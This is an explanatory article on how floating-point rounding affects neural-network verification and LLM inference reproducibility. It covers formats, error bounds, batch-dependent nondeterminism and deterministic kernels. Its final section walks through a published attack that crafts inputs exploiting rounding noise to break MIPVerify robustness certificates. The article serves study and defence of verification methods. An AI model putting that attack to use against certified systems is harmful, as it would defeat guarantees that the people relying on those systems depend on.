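# Floating-point rounding in the verification and oversight of neural networks

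## How does the arithmetic a network runs in differ from real arithmetic?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. The function is defined over real numbers, which have unlimited precision. A computer cannot store arbitrary real numbers exactly, so it runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of most operations to the nearest number that fits. The computed output usually agrees with the exact one to several digits, and the difference does not matter for most purposes.

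People who verify networks need to account for the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network has some property, for instance that no small change to a photograph will change the label the network gives it. Most verification programs prove such statements about the function on real numbers. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network arrives at its outputs, generally works with the same idealised function. Whether a proof about that function also holds for the network running on a computer depends on details of floating-point arithmetic. Goldberg remarked in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* that many people consider the subject esoteric, even though computers use it everywhere.

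### What a layer computes

A network consists of layers. Each layer receives a vector z of n numbers, multiplies it by a matrix W of weights, adds a vector b of biases and applies an activation function φ to every entry:

output = φ(Wz + b)

Each neuron in the layer therefore computes a dot product, w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + … + w_n z_n, plus its bias. A common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Its last layer computes one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class. The prediction stays the same as long as the margin against every competitor remains positive.

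Nearly all of a network's arithmetic is in its dot products. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) works with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, each represented by 3,072 numbers. The first layer has 512 neurons, so it performs about 1.6 million multiplications and about as many additions per image. The result of any of these operations may be rounded. ReLU adds no rounding because it returns either zero or its input, but computing a smooth activation such as the sigmoid does.

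### Floating-point formats

A floating-point format is a finite set of numbers. Each has a sign, a significand (its digits) and an exponent (its scale), much like scientific notation in base two. The survey *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) defines a format with p significand bits as the set of numbers M × 2^(e − p + 1), where M is a whole number smaller than 2^p in absolute value and the exponent e lies between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.

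Their toy example has three significand bits and exponents from −2 to 2. Between 1 and 2 it contains 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. From 4 up to its maximum of 7, it contains only the whole numbers. The gaps double at every power of two, so stored numbers have about the same relative accuracy whatever their size, except near zero. The smallest normal number, meaning the smallest one with a full three-bit significand, is 1/4. The subnormal numbers below it are 3/16, 1/8 and 1/16, which are evenly spaced and have fewer significant bits the closer they are to zero.

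Four formats matter for networks:

| Format | Significand bits (p) | Unit roundoff (u) | Smallest normal number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 2^-53 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-16 | 2.2 × 10^-308 | 1.8 × 10^308 |
| float32 | 24 | 2^-24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^-8 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float16 | 11 | 2^-11 ≈ 4.9 × 10^-4 | 6.1 × 10^-5 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2^-8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^-3 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 3.4 × 10^38 |

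The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that one operation can make when the hardware rounds to the nearest number in the format, as long as the result stays within the normal range. It equals 2^-p. (Some authors give float32 a 23-bit significand. The leading bit of a normal number is always 1, so the hardware does not store it.)

The first three formats belong to IEEE-754, the standard that manufacturers have followed since 1985. Before it, their machines were mutually incompatible. Its designers intended float16 for storage only, but it came to be used for arithmetic because training networks takes so much computation. bfloat16 came out of machine learning. Experiments at Google suggested that training is more sensitive to the range of the exponent than to precision, so bfloat16 keeps nearly the whole range of float32 but cuts the significand to 8 bits. *What is bfloat16 arithmetic*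 (2020) gives its precision as about three decimal digits, compared with eight for float32 and sixteen for float64. Formats of 8 and even 4 bits have followed.

### Rounding, underflow and overflow

Even storing a constant can require rounding. The number 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, so float32 stores the nearest number it can represent, about 0.1000000015. For the four basic operations and the square root, IEEE-754 requires hardware to return the exact result rounded once. The default mode rounds to the nearest representable number, and when the exact result is halfway between two neighbours, it chooses the one with an even significand.

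Underflow happens at the small end of the range. The exact product of 0.001 and 0.001 is one millionth, which is well below float16's smallest normal number, in the region where float16 numbers are 2^-24 apart. Float16 rounds the product to the nearest of these, 17 × 2^-24, or about 0.00000101. The error is 1.3 per cent, while the format's unit roundoff is 0.05 per cent. If both factors were ten times smaller, the result would be exactly zero.

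Some systems skip the subnormal range. Under flush-to-zero, the product of 0.001 and 0.001 in float16 is 0. Skipping subnormals simplifies the hardware, because a multiplier drops an almost fixed number of trailing bits when the product is normal but a varying number when it is subnormal, which takes extra circuitry and possibly extra time. Boldo and colleagues describe processors that leave subnormals out, others that emulate them slowly in software, and others that let the programmer switch them off. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, flushes float32 subnormals to zero, according to Murray. *Half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018) notes that Intel's version of bfloat16 has no subnormal numbers. With flushing, two different numbers can have a difference of zero. In float32, 1.5 × 2^-126 and 2^-126 are both normal, but their exact difference, 2^-127, is subnormal,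 so a machine that flushes returns 0.

The largest finite float16 number is 65,504. When rounding to nearest, the standard turns any result of 65,520 or more into infinity, so 300 × 300 gives infinity. Infinity then tends to spread through later calculations. Infinity minus infinity, or infinity times zero, gives NaN ("not a number"), and further arithmetic on a NaN also gives NaN. Overflow can also occur in the middle of a calculation whose final answer is within range. In float16, 60,000 + 60,000 − 60,000 gives infinity when evaluated from left to right, but 60,000 if the subtraction is done first.

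### Why the order of a sum matters

The order of operations can change the result even when nothing overflows. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which correctly evaluates to 1 in float64 but to 0 in float32. Just above 2^24, or 16,777,216, float32 numbers are 2 apart, so 16,777,217 lies exactly halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. Ties round to the number with the even significand, here 16,777,216, so the 1 is lost before the subtraction.

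In float32, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 evaluated from left to right gives 0, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 because the first two terms cancel exactly. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative: (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ. It is still commutative, so a + b always equals b + a, and the difference comes only from the grouping. A wider format makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't remove them, since 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 in float64.

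A neuron with three inputs and weights 1, 1 and −1 computes this kind of sum. The mathematical definition of its dot product doesn't specify an order for the additions, but a machine has to do them in some order, which the person who trained the network rarely chooses. To use several processor cores at once, software cuts a long sum into blocks, sends the blocks to different cores and adds up the partial results. The block size may depend on the cache, the width of the processor's vector unit, or which cores are free at that moment. Many compilers may also fuse a multiplication and the addition after it into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. As a result, even repeated runs on the same graphics processor can produce slightly different outputs, as Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAO*, a paper on checking computations carried out on someone else's hardware.

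### How far the error can grow

Numerical analysts describe a single operation with a short formula, the standard model of floating-point error. For two numbers x and y in the format, and op standing for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division,

fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + d) + e

where fl(…) is the computed result. The term d is a relative error, at most u in size. The term e is an absolute error, which takes over when the result is subnormal and a relative bound no longer holds. Its size is at most half the smallest subnormal number, which is 2^-25 in float16, 2^-150 in float32 and 2^-1075 in float64. In any one operation only one of the two terms can differ from zero.

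For addition and subtraction, e is always 0. Every number in a format is a multiple of the format's smallest subnormal number, so the sum of two of them is too, and a sum small enough to be subnormal is already in the format and needs no rounding. With flush-to-zero, e can be nonzero even for addition and subtraction. *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002), a chapter of Nicholas Higham's textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*, gives the limit on e in that case as the smallest normal number. In float32 that is 2^24, or nearly 17 million, times the usual limit. The numbers are still minute, around 10^-38, so the change matters mainly where later operations magnify them. The formula also assumes that nothing overflows, which a proof has to establish separately.

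Applying the formula again and again gives a bound for a whole dot product. Adding three numbers from left to right produces ((x_1 + x_2)(1 + d_1) + x_3)(1 + d_2), so x_1 and x_2 each carry two error factors and x_3 carries one. In a dot product of length n, every term goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, whatever the order. It collects at most n factors, each between 1 − u and 1 + u, and their product differs from 1 by at most

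γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1

The computed dot product therefore lies within γ_n × (|w_1 z_1| + … + |w_n z_n|) of the exact one, apart from a tiny allowance for underflow. Textbooks often use the slightly larger nu/(1 − nu), which is a valid bound only when nu is below 1. Murray keeps the exact expression, which works for every n and u.

The error scales with the sum of the terms' absolute values, which can be far larger than the answer. In 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the absolute values add up to about 2^25. Boldo and colleagues give a slightly sharper bound for plain sums, (n − 1)u times that total, which is about 4 here. The actual error was 1, the same size as the correct answer.

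Margins are subject to the same effect, because a margin is the difference between two scores that may be close together. Subtracting two floating-point numbers within a factor of two of each other is exact (a theorem Sterbenz published in 1974), but the scores have already been rounded. Near 1,000, float16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so scores of 1000.1 and 1000.2 both round to 1000. The computed margin is then zero, and the predicted class depends on how the software breaks ties.

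When n times u is small, γ_n is roughly equal to it. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image in float32, n times u is about 0.00018, so rounding can shift a first-layer dot product by at most about 0.02 per cent of the sum of its absolute terms. In float16, n times u is 3,072/2,048 = 1.5, and γ_n is about 3.5. Once n times u exceeds 1, the bound allows an error larger than the sum of the absolute terms. The exact dot product cannot exceed that sum, so the bound, though still valid, no longer determines even the sign of the answer. Murray's certifier, a program that issues robustness certificates, rejects any network with a layer in which n times u reaches 1, so it rejects the CIFAR-10 network in float16.

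Float16 sums can have large rounding errors, but it does not follow that float16 networks compute nonsense, because the error depends on the order of the additions and the precision used for them. Adding 3,072 ones from left to right in float16 gives 2,048, which is a third too low, because 2,049 is not in the format and each further addition is a tie that rounds back to 2,048. Adding the ones in blocks of 64 and then adding the block totals gives exactly 3,072. Grouping also lowers the worst-case bound, which depends on how many additions a single term passes through. Adding in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on takes only 12 rounds for 3,072 terms. With one multiplication included, the bound is about 13u, or 0.006 in float16, compared with 1.5 for left-to-right addition. A verifier can use the smaller bound only if it has reliable information about the order. Many accelerators also multiply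 float16 numbers but add the products in float32, so the much smaller u of float32 applies to the additions.

Typical errors are smaller still. An old rule of thumb replaces n by its square root, which for 3,072 terms in float16 reduces n times u from 1.5 to about 0.03. The rule treats rounding errors as independent random variables, which they are not, and Higham's chapter calls such statistical models approximations whose usefulness has to be checked. Yao and colleagues ran several networks in float32 on four kinds of graphics processor and, for transformers (the architecture behind language models), found per-operation errors 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. So a value of n times u above 1 limits what anyone can prove from the standard model, but it doesn't reliably predict what a network will do on an ordinary input. The typical figures are less reassuring when somebody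 else chooses the weights or the inputs, since that person can search for the rare cases that produce large errors.

### What a verifier proves

The property that recurs throughout this subject is robustness. Take a network N, an input x and a distance ε. The network is robust at x if every input within ε of x receives the same class as x:

for every x' with ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε, class of N(x') = class of N(x)

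Equivalently, the class predicted at x keeps a positive margin over every other class throughout the region. The bars denote a measure of distance. Murray uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In that work, ε is usually 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Testing cannot establish such a property, because an image made of thousands of numbers has far too many neighbours to try them all. Boldo and colleagues recommend trying every input when a function takes just two 16-bit numbers, but that is only about four billion cases. A verifier analyses the region as a whole, often by computing limits on the scores that hold everywhere inside it. Its result can be yes, no or unknown, and a yes is called a certificate.

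A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven, and complete if it proves every true property. Either is trivial to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "yes" is complete. Szász and colleagues give a more realistic example of a complete but unsound verifier, which searches for an input with a different class and reports the network as robust if it finds none. It confirms every true case, because there is no such input to find, but it will also confirm some false ones, because a search can miss inputs that exist. Unsoundness is the failure that matters for safety, because an unsound verifier issues wrong certificates, whereas an incomplete one only leaves some robust inputs without a certificate.

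### Three computations

Both definitions leave open what "the network" refers to, so we need to distinguish three computations. The exact network is the function on real numbers that the weights and architecture define. The deployed network is the function that a particular machine computes. Szász and colleagues write it as r(x; θ, E), where θ is the weights and E is the environment: the number format, the hardware, the software's optimisations, the order of operations and any randomness in them. If the order can change from run to run, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all outputs that have some chance of occurring, and a guarantee has to hold for every one of them. The third computation is the verifier's own. The verifier is a program that usually runs in floating point, so the bounds it computes contain rounding errors that don't depend on how the network runs.

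Designers of verifiers have long paid attention to that last source of error. Many of their programs use interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and the certifier that Murray builds on calculates with exact fractions. With such precautions, a verifier can be theoretically sound, meaning sound for the exact network, even if it computes in floating point. Practical soundness requires a certificate to hold for every output the deployed network can produce. Szász and colleagues argue that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, and that running the verifier in perfect arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still be about the exact network.

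Rounding can make the deployed network's margin smaller or larger than the exact network's. If the exact margin at some nearby input is positive but tiny, rounding may push it to zero or below, and a certificate that is correct for the exact network is then false for the deployed one. If the exact margin is slightly negative, rounding may raise it to zero, so the deployed network passes a test for margins of at least zero that the exact network fails. The two networks also have different sets of possible inputs, because the deployed network can only receive numbers that its format contains.

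In real arithmetic, a ReLU network is continuous, and its output changes by at most a fixed multiple, called the Lipschitz constant, of the change in its input. Some verifiers rely entirely on this constant. Murray observes that the deployed network has no such constant, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are.

Szász and colleagues attribute the problem more to the unpredictable order of operations than to the size of rounding errors. The standard model partly accounts for this because γ_n holds for every order, but only if each operation follows IEEE-754. Boldo and colleagues reported in 2023 that most ordinary processors followed the standard and that graphics processors had improved a great deal. They judged that the specialised cores that run much of machine learning were still far from following it. These cores often came with so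 little documentation that researchers had to infer the arithmetic from carefully designed tests. Anyone who wants to prove something about a network running on such a core must first find out how the core does its arithmetic.

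## How much do real deployments of one network differ?

Two computers can run the same network on the same input and produce different outputs, because each adds numbers in its own order and rounds as it goes. In image classifiers, the differences are usually in the last few digits of the scores and rarely change the predicted class. In language models, such differences can lead to visibly different texts, because the model generates hundreds or thousands of tokens in a row and each token affects the later ones.

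### Where the differences arise

A processor's vector unit computes a dot product with a few thousand terms by working on several terms at once. If its registers are 256 bits wide, each can hold eight float32 numbers, so the unit keeps eight running totals and merges them at the end. With 512-bit registers it keeps sixteen, so the terms are grouped differently.

Fusing a multiplication with the addition after it can also change the result. Suppose a float32 program squares 1 + 2^-12 and then subtracts 1 + 2^-11. With two separate operations the result is 0, because the square rounds to 1 + 2^-11. A fused operation rounds only once and returns the exact answer, 2^-24.

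Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of their matrix multiplication on specialised units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that these units cut off low-order bits instead of rounding to nearest as in the IEEE standard, and that the width of their intermediate results differs between hardware generations. Nvidia does not document either behaviour. A program that nominally uses float32 may run on tensor cores in the TF32 format, which keeps the range of float32 but rounds the inputs to the precision of float16.

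Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, can also vary in how the software computes each convolution. It can use an ordinary matrix product. It can also use Winograd's method, which transforms the image and the filter to save multiplications, or a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a simple product of frequencies. These methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the transformations introduce their own rounding errors. Compilers such as XLA also rewrite a network's whole sequence of operations to suit the hardware.

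Batch size is a less obvious cause. A server normally processes several users' requests in a batch. A large batch provides enough work for every core to compute complete dot products. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each dot product among several cores and adds up the partial sums. A request can therefore get slightly different results depending on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

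The number format determines the size of all these rounding errors. Converting the weights to a narrower format can also change them, and the network would then compute a different function even in exact arithmetic.

### Image classifiers on 75 platforms

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran trained image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations with one version of TensorFlow. The same model and input produced up to 26 different vectors of output scores.

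The 64 configurations without a GPU produced between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the model, and each machine always reproduced its own. The differences came mainly from the vector unit. Processors with two cores fell into five groups by output, while those with sixteen or more fell into only three. With many cores, each core's share of the work became too small for the widest registers, so newer and older Intel processors added numbers in the same order.

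The 11 GPUs produced between 8 and 10 different outputs, and 39 of 99 GPU results were not repeatable even on the same machine. Schlögl and colleagues traced this to the choice of convolution algorithm. Before processing the first image, the software times each candidate algorithm once on random data and keeps the fastest, so a momentary delay elsewhere in the computer can change which one it picks. In 33 sessions on one Nvidia P100, the software chose six sequences of algorithms, which led to four different outputs. Once the researchers controlled for such choices, every result was repeatable. They did not switch on XLA, so their figures do not include the effect of compiler rewrites.

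On a set of CPU configurations, a network for CIFAR-10 gave nine different outputs in float32, but only three in float16 and four in float64. In float16, coarse rounding can merge two slightly different results into one. In float64, the weights still had only float32's digits, which left spare bits to absorb errors in the sums. But these counts don't measure how far apart the outputs are. A disagreement in the last bit is 8,192 times larger, relative to the number, in float16 than in float32.

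Differences can also disappear inside a network. If two machines compute slightly different negative numbers, ReLU turns both into zero. The predicted label is even less sensitive to small differences. In one example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors classify a picture of clothing as a shirt with confidence 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gives the same label with confidence 0.98742346. On an input close to the boundary between two classes, the Intel processors return "shirt" with confidence 0.50000011 and the AMD processor returns "coat" with confidence 0.49999996. Such label changes were rare on natural images, but an attacker can search for inputs that cause them.

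### When the order changes from run to run

Some GPU programs let many cores add to one running total in whatever order they finish. In these atomic additions, the hardware guarantees that every term is added, but not in what order. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied whether differences in this order alone can change a classification.

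They began with a classifier that computes one dot product of length 1,000 and checks its sign. For a point exactly on the boundary, the computed value varied over a range about three times as wide across simulated reorderings as across 1,000 actual runs. As they moved the point away from the boundary in small steps, its class stopped varying between actual runs after 700 steps, but some simulated orders still changed it until step 2,400. Repeating a computation many times can therefore miss orders that produce a different answer.

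Graph neural networks are more realistic examples, because each node adds up messages from its neighbours, often with atomic additions. The researchers trained 100 copies of a ten-layer network on a standard collection of linked scientific papers, ran each copy 10,000 times and counted a paper as misclassified if any run got it wrong. The copies classified an average of 405 out of 500 papers correctly, the same as with a fixed order of addition. An optimisation program that searched for harmful orders lowered the average to 402. On inputs that an attacker had already pushed towards the decision boundary, the search lowered the count from 316 to 298 in one test.

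The search assumes that every order is possible, but a real GPU may never produce the worst one. Still, Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that the order changes in practice with what other programs are running on the same GPU and how its owner partitions it between users. Limiting the GPU's power consumption had no noticeable effect.

### Language models and batch size

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. At temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, the software always picks the token with the highest score. Nothing in this procedure is random, yet commercial services often give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero.

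*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) attributes differences in a server's outputs for the same request to changes in batch size, which depends on other users' requests. The GPU routines that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, add in a different order when the batch size changes. Many people had blamed the order in which parallel threads finish, as Yuan, Li and colleagues did in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). That order affects atomic additions, but running a language model normally involves none, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's researchers also multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

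One demonstration multiplies a row of 4,096 numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The largest difference between the two results is 1,669. The inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000, and the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to about two billion, so the difference is less than a millionth of that total. It is also about 300 times smaller than the worst-case bound on float32 rounding error for a dot product of this length.

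Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

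### How a near-tie becomes a different text

The margin between the two highest scores determines whether a rounding difference matters. Let z(w) be the score of the winning token w on one system, z(v) the score of a competitor v, and Δz the change in a score on a second system. The second system chooses a different token exactly when some competitor v satisfies

Δz(v) − Δz(w) > z(w) − z(v)

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) states this condition for the case where neither system has an exact tie. The choice can change only if the difference between two scores changes, so raising all the scores equally has no effect. Once the choices differ, the two systems continue from different texts, and even perfect arithmetic from then on would not make their outputs match again.

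Yuan and colleagues give a typical example in bfloat16. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. In the first run, the gap between the two scores, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, was 0.125. Bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if the scores are in that range, changing the last bit of one is enough to close the gap. Coarse spacing also produces many exact ties. When Du and colleagues ran a small model on 100 mathematics problems in both bfloat16 and float16, 59 of the answers diverged, and in 30 of these the top two scores had been exactly equal.

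Most decisions are not close to a tie. Cooper and colleagues examined 2.6 million decisions by three models and found median margins between 4 and 19 units on this logarithmic scale. A margin of 4 means that the leading token is about 55 times as probable as the second. But about 1 per cent of margins were below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was below 0.001. For small x, the share of margins below x was roughly proportional to x, with a factor between 0.06 and 0.17.

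This gives a rough estimate of how often texts diverge. Moving from one type of GPU to another changed the margin by a median of 0.063 in bfloat16. With a factor of 0.1, about 0.63 per cent of margins are smaller than that change. Half the changes widen the margin, so the chance of a flip is about 0.3 per cent per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − (1 − 0.00315)^1000, or about 96 per cent. In float32, the median change between two of the GPU types was 0.000018, and the same calculation gives about 0.1 per cent over 1,000 tokens. Cooper and colleagues used a fuller version of this model, which typically predicted about 1.5 times the divergence they measured.

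In their measurements, models running in bfloat16 produced different texts on at least two of three Nvidia GPU types for between 31 and 100 per cent of problems. Because the number of flips is proportional to the noise, ten times less noise gives about ten times fewer flips, and no format is precise enough to remove them altogether.

To guarantee that a flip can't happen, a verifier has to use the largest possible change in any score, because a flip is impossible only when the margin is sure to be more than twice that change. But the largest change among tens of thousands of scores is an outlier, and Du and colleagues note that it rarely belongs to one of the top two tokens. The typical change in their small model was 0.026, and they could predict flips fairly well from that figure and the margin, so someone estimating the reliability of a test score can use the typical change.

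### Effects on accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these flips affect test results. They ran four models at temperature zero on twelve configurations, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives standard deviations across these configurations for two of the models. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

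| Model and test | Measure | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | Accuracy (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| | Answer length (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | Accuracy (percentage points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| | Answer length (tokens) | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME'24 | Accuracy (percentage points) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
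| | Answer length (tokens) | 119 | 50 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | Accuracy (percentage points) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| | Answer length (tokens) | 124 | 41 | 3 |

The DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, which writes long chains of thought before it answers. More tokens mean more chances of a flip, and Yuan and colleagues found that the top candidates for the next token were often nearly tied in such models. The difference in length is partly due to the set-up, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. The 9.15-point figure is also less dramatic given that a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On the larger test the spread was about one point, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

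Float16 was usually steadier than bfloat16, and float32 was far steadier than either. On MATH500, more than 90 per cent of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 per cent in float32.

Runs that produce different text often reach the same answer. When Du and colleagues compared bfloat16 and float16, the small model wrote identical text on 41 of the 100 mathematics problems and reached the same final number on 58. On a programming test, another model's code had the same outcome on 97.6 per cent of tasks when run, although only 26.2 per cent of the texts matched. Similar averages can also hide changes in individual answers. That second model solved 27 of 100 mathematics problems in one format and 28 in the other, but 19 problems went from right to wrong or the reverse.

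Some differences between deployments have causes other than rounding. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt included the current date, so a test that ran past midnight gave the model different inputs, and the resulting change in outputs looked like a hardware effect. *Ekka* (2026), a study of 70 reported non-crashing faults in language-model software, attributes about 19 per cent of them purely to floating-point precision and the rest to mistakes in the software, the model code or the kernels.

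### Eight-bit and four-bit formats

Many services now store weights or intermediate results in eight bits or fewer. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compares the effect of this with that of batching on 3,380 test questions. Several speed-up techniques that leave the output unchanged in exact arithmetic altered about as many grades as sending the same requests in a different order. With kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, these techniques reproduced every token. Eight-bit floating point (FP8) still changed results under those kernels. Using it for the cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens changed 3.9 per cent of grades and 58 per cent of texts, and using it for the weights changed 3.4 per cent of grades and 56 per cent of texts. A fixed order of addition cannot undo these changes, because the roundings into FP8 differ from those in the 16-bit model.

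Four-bit formats cause larger changes. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) cites a user's test of a nine-billion-parameter model on 1,400 records. The FP8 version agreed with the bfloat16 version on 98.8 per cent of them, and a version in NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, on 94.3 per cent. Two programs running the model in bfloat16 agreed on 99.8 per cent.

The same paper describes an experiment in which Chen (2026) replaced only the kernel that multiplies eight-bit integers. With either kernel, a small language model repeated its output bit for bit after every restart, but none of the texts it generated matched between the two kernels. Repeatable output from one deployment therefore doesn't show what another deployment of the same weights will produce.

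### Reproducible inference

Thinking Machines Lab made its kernels batch-invariant, so a request gets the same bits whatever the batch size. The kernel for matrix products uses the same configuration for every batch. The kernel for attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, fixes the size of each block of the sum instead of the number of blocks. A sum over 1,000 items always consists of three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

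The deterministic kernels made matrix products about 20 per cent slower. A test workload on a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26, which fell to 42 after the researchers improved the attention kernel. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, have since added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version in the same month that the original kernels were released.

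Newer deterministic systems are much faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that existing deterministic modes have 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal delay per token. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, so their system fixes only the few settings that software would otherwise choose based on the batch, and its delay is 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal one. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant so that ordinary kernels always add in the same order, which increases the delay by 5.4 to 6.9 per cent.

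The deterministic modes do not yet remove every difference. *Vosti*, a system from September 2026, comes with a stricter test that requires every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state to give bitwise identical scores at every position. *Vosti* (2026) reports that both vLLM's and SGLang's modes fail this test when the server changes the batch size, splits a long prompt differently or reuses earlier results.

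A fixed order helps verification by leaving only one possible output for each input. That output still contains rounding errors, and the fixed order is usually specific to one type of GPU.

Cooper and colleagues removed most of that last restriction. Their kernels avoid tensor cores, use only float32 operations whose results the IEEE standard specifies to the last bit, and choose the order of addition from the matrix dimensions alone. The matrix products were identical on all three GPU types, but attention still ran on the manufacturer's kernels. In eleven of twelve combinations of model and test, the texts matched on every problem. In the twelfth, one token out of 381,426 differed. A tiny discrepancy in attention on the H100, one of the three GPU types, had grown from layer to layer until two candidate tokens were exactly tied.

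## How has rounding broken proven guarantees?

Rounding seldom changes the label of an ordinary photograph, but a certificate covers every input in a region, so a single exception makes it false. Since 2020, several research groups have looked for such exceptions and found them in certificates from verifiers and certifiers whose mathematics is correct for real numbers.

### Images with almost no margin

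In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier for ReLU networks. MIPVerify turns the network and the region of allowed inputs into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables record whether each ReLU passes its input on or returns zero. Gurobi, a commercial solver, then searches the region for the input with the smallest margin. If that margin is positive, MIPVerify certifies the image. Otherwise, the input Gurobi found is a counterexample.

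The attack needs an image for which the smallest margin in its neighbourhood is positive but almost zero. Gradually darkening a certified test image produces one if the network gives a black image a different label. The smallest margin is positive at full brightness and negative by the time the image is black. Because the exact network is continuous, the margin passes through zero at some brightness in between. Jia and Rinard narrowed down this brightness until MIPVerify certified one version of the image but not another whose brightness differed by less than one part in ten million.

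They then needed the smallest-margin input near the darkened image. They asked MIPVerify to prove that the margin stayed above a threshold, and raised the threshold until the proof failed. MIPVerify then returned an input whose margin was within about 10^-7 of the smallest possible.

The last step was to change small patches of this input at random, by at most 2 × 10^-7 per pixel, and keep any change that lowered the deployed network's margin. This works because rounding adds noise to the network's scores, so a random search can find an input where the noise pushes the margin below zero. When the researchers changed a single pixel by up to one millionth, the scores jumped about irregularly. No ReLU switched on or off over that range, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have changed linearly.

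Jia and Rinard trained one small network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and picked 32 certified test images from each dataset. No pixel could change by more than 0.1 for MNIST or 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They tested every image on five implementations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, which gave 320 cases. In 82 of them they found an input that violated the certificate:

| Method of computing the convolutions | MNIST (out of 32) | CIFAR-10 (out of 32) |
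|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd's method | 7 | 25 |

Winograd's method has larger rounding errors than the others and accounts for 32 of the 82 successes. The counts differ between implementations because each has its own pattern of errors and needs its own search.

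The overall success rate of 26 per cent depends partly on the solver's speed. Gurobi often becomes very slow when the margin is close to zero, and some attempts failed because it ran out of time while the margin was still too large. In 35 cases the deployed network's margin was below 8.3 × 10^-7 before the random search began, and the attack succeeded in all of them. In 18 of these the margin was already negative, so no search was necessary.

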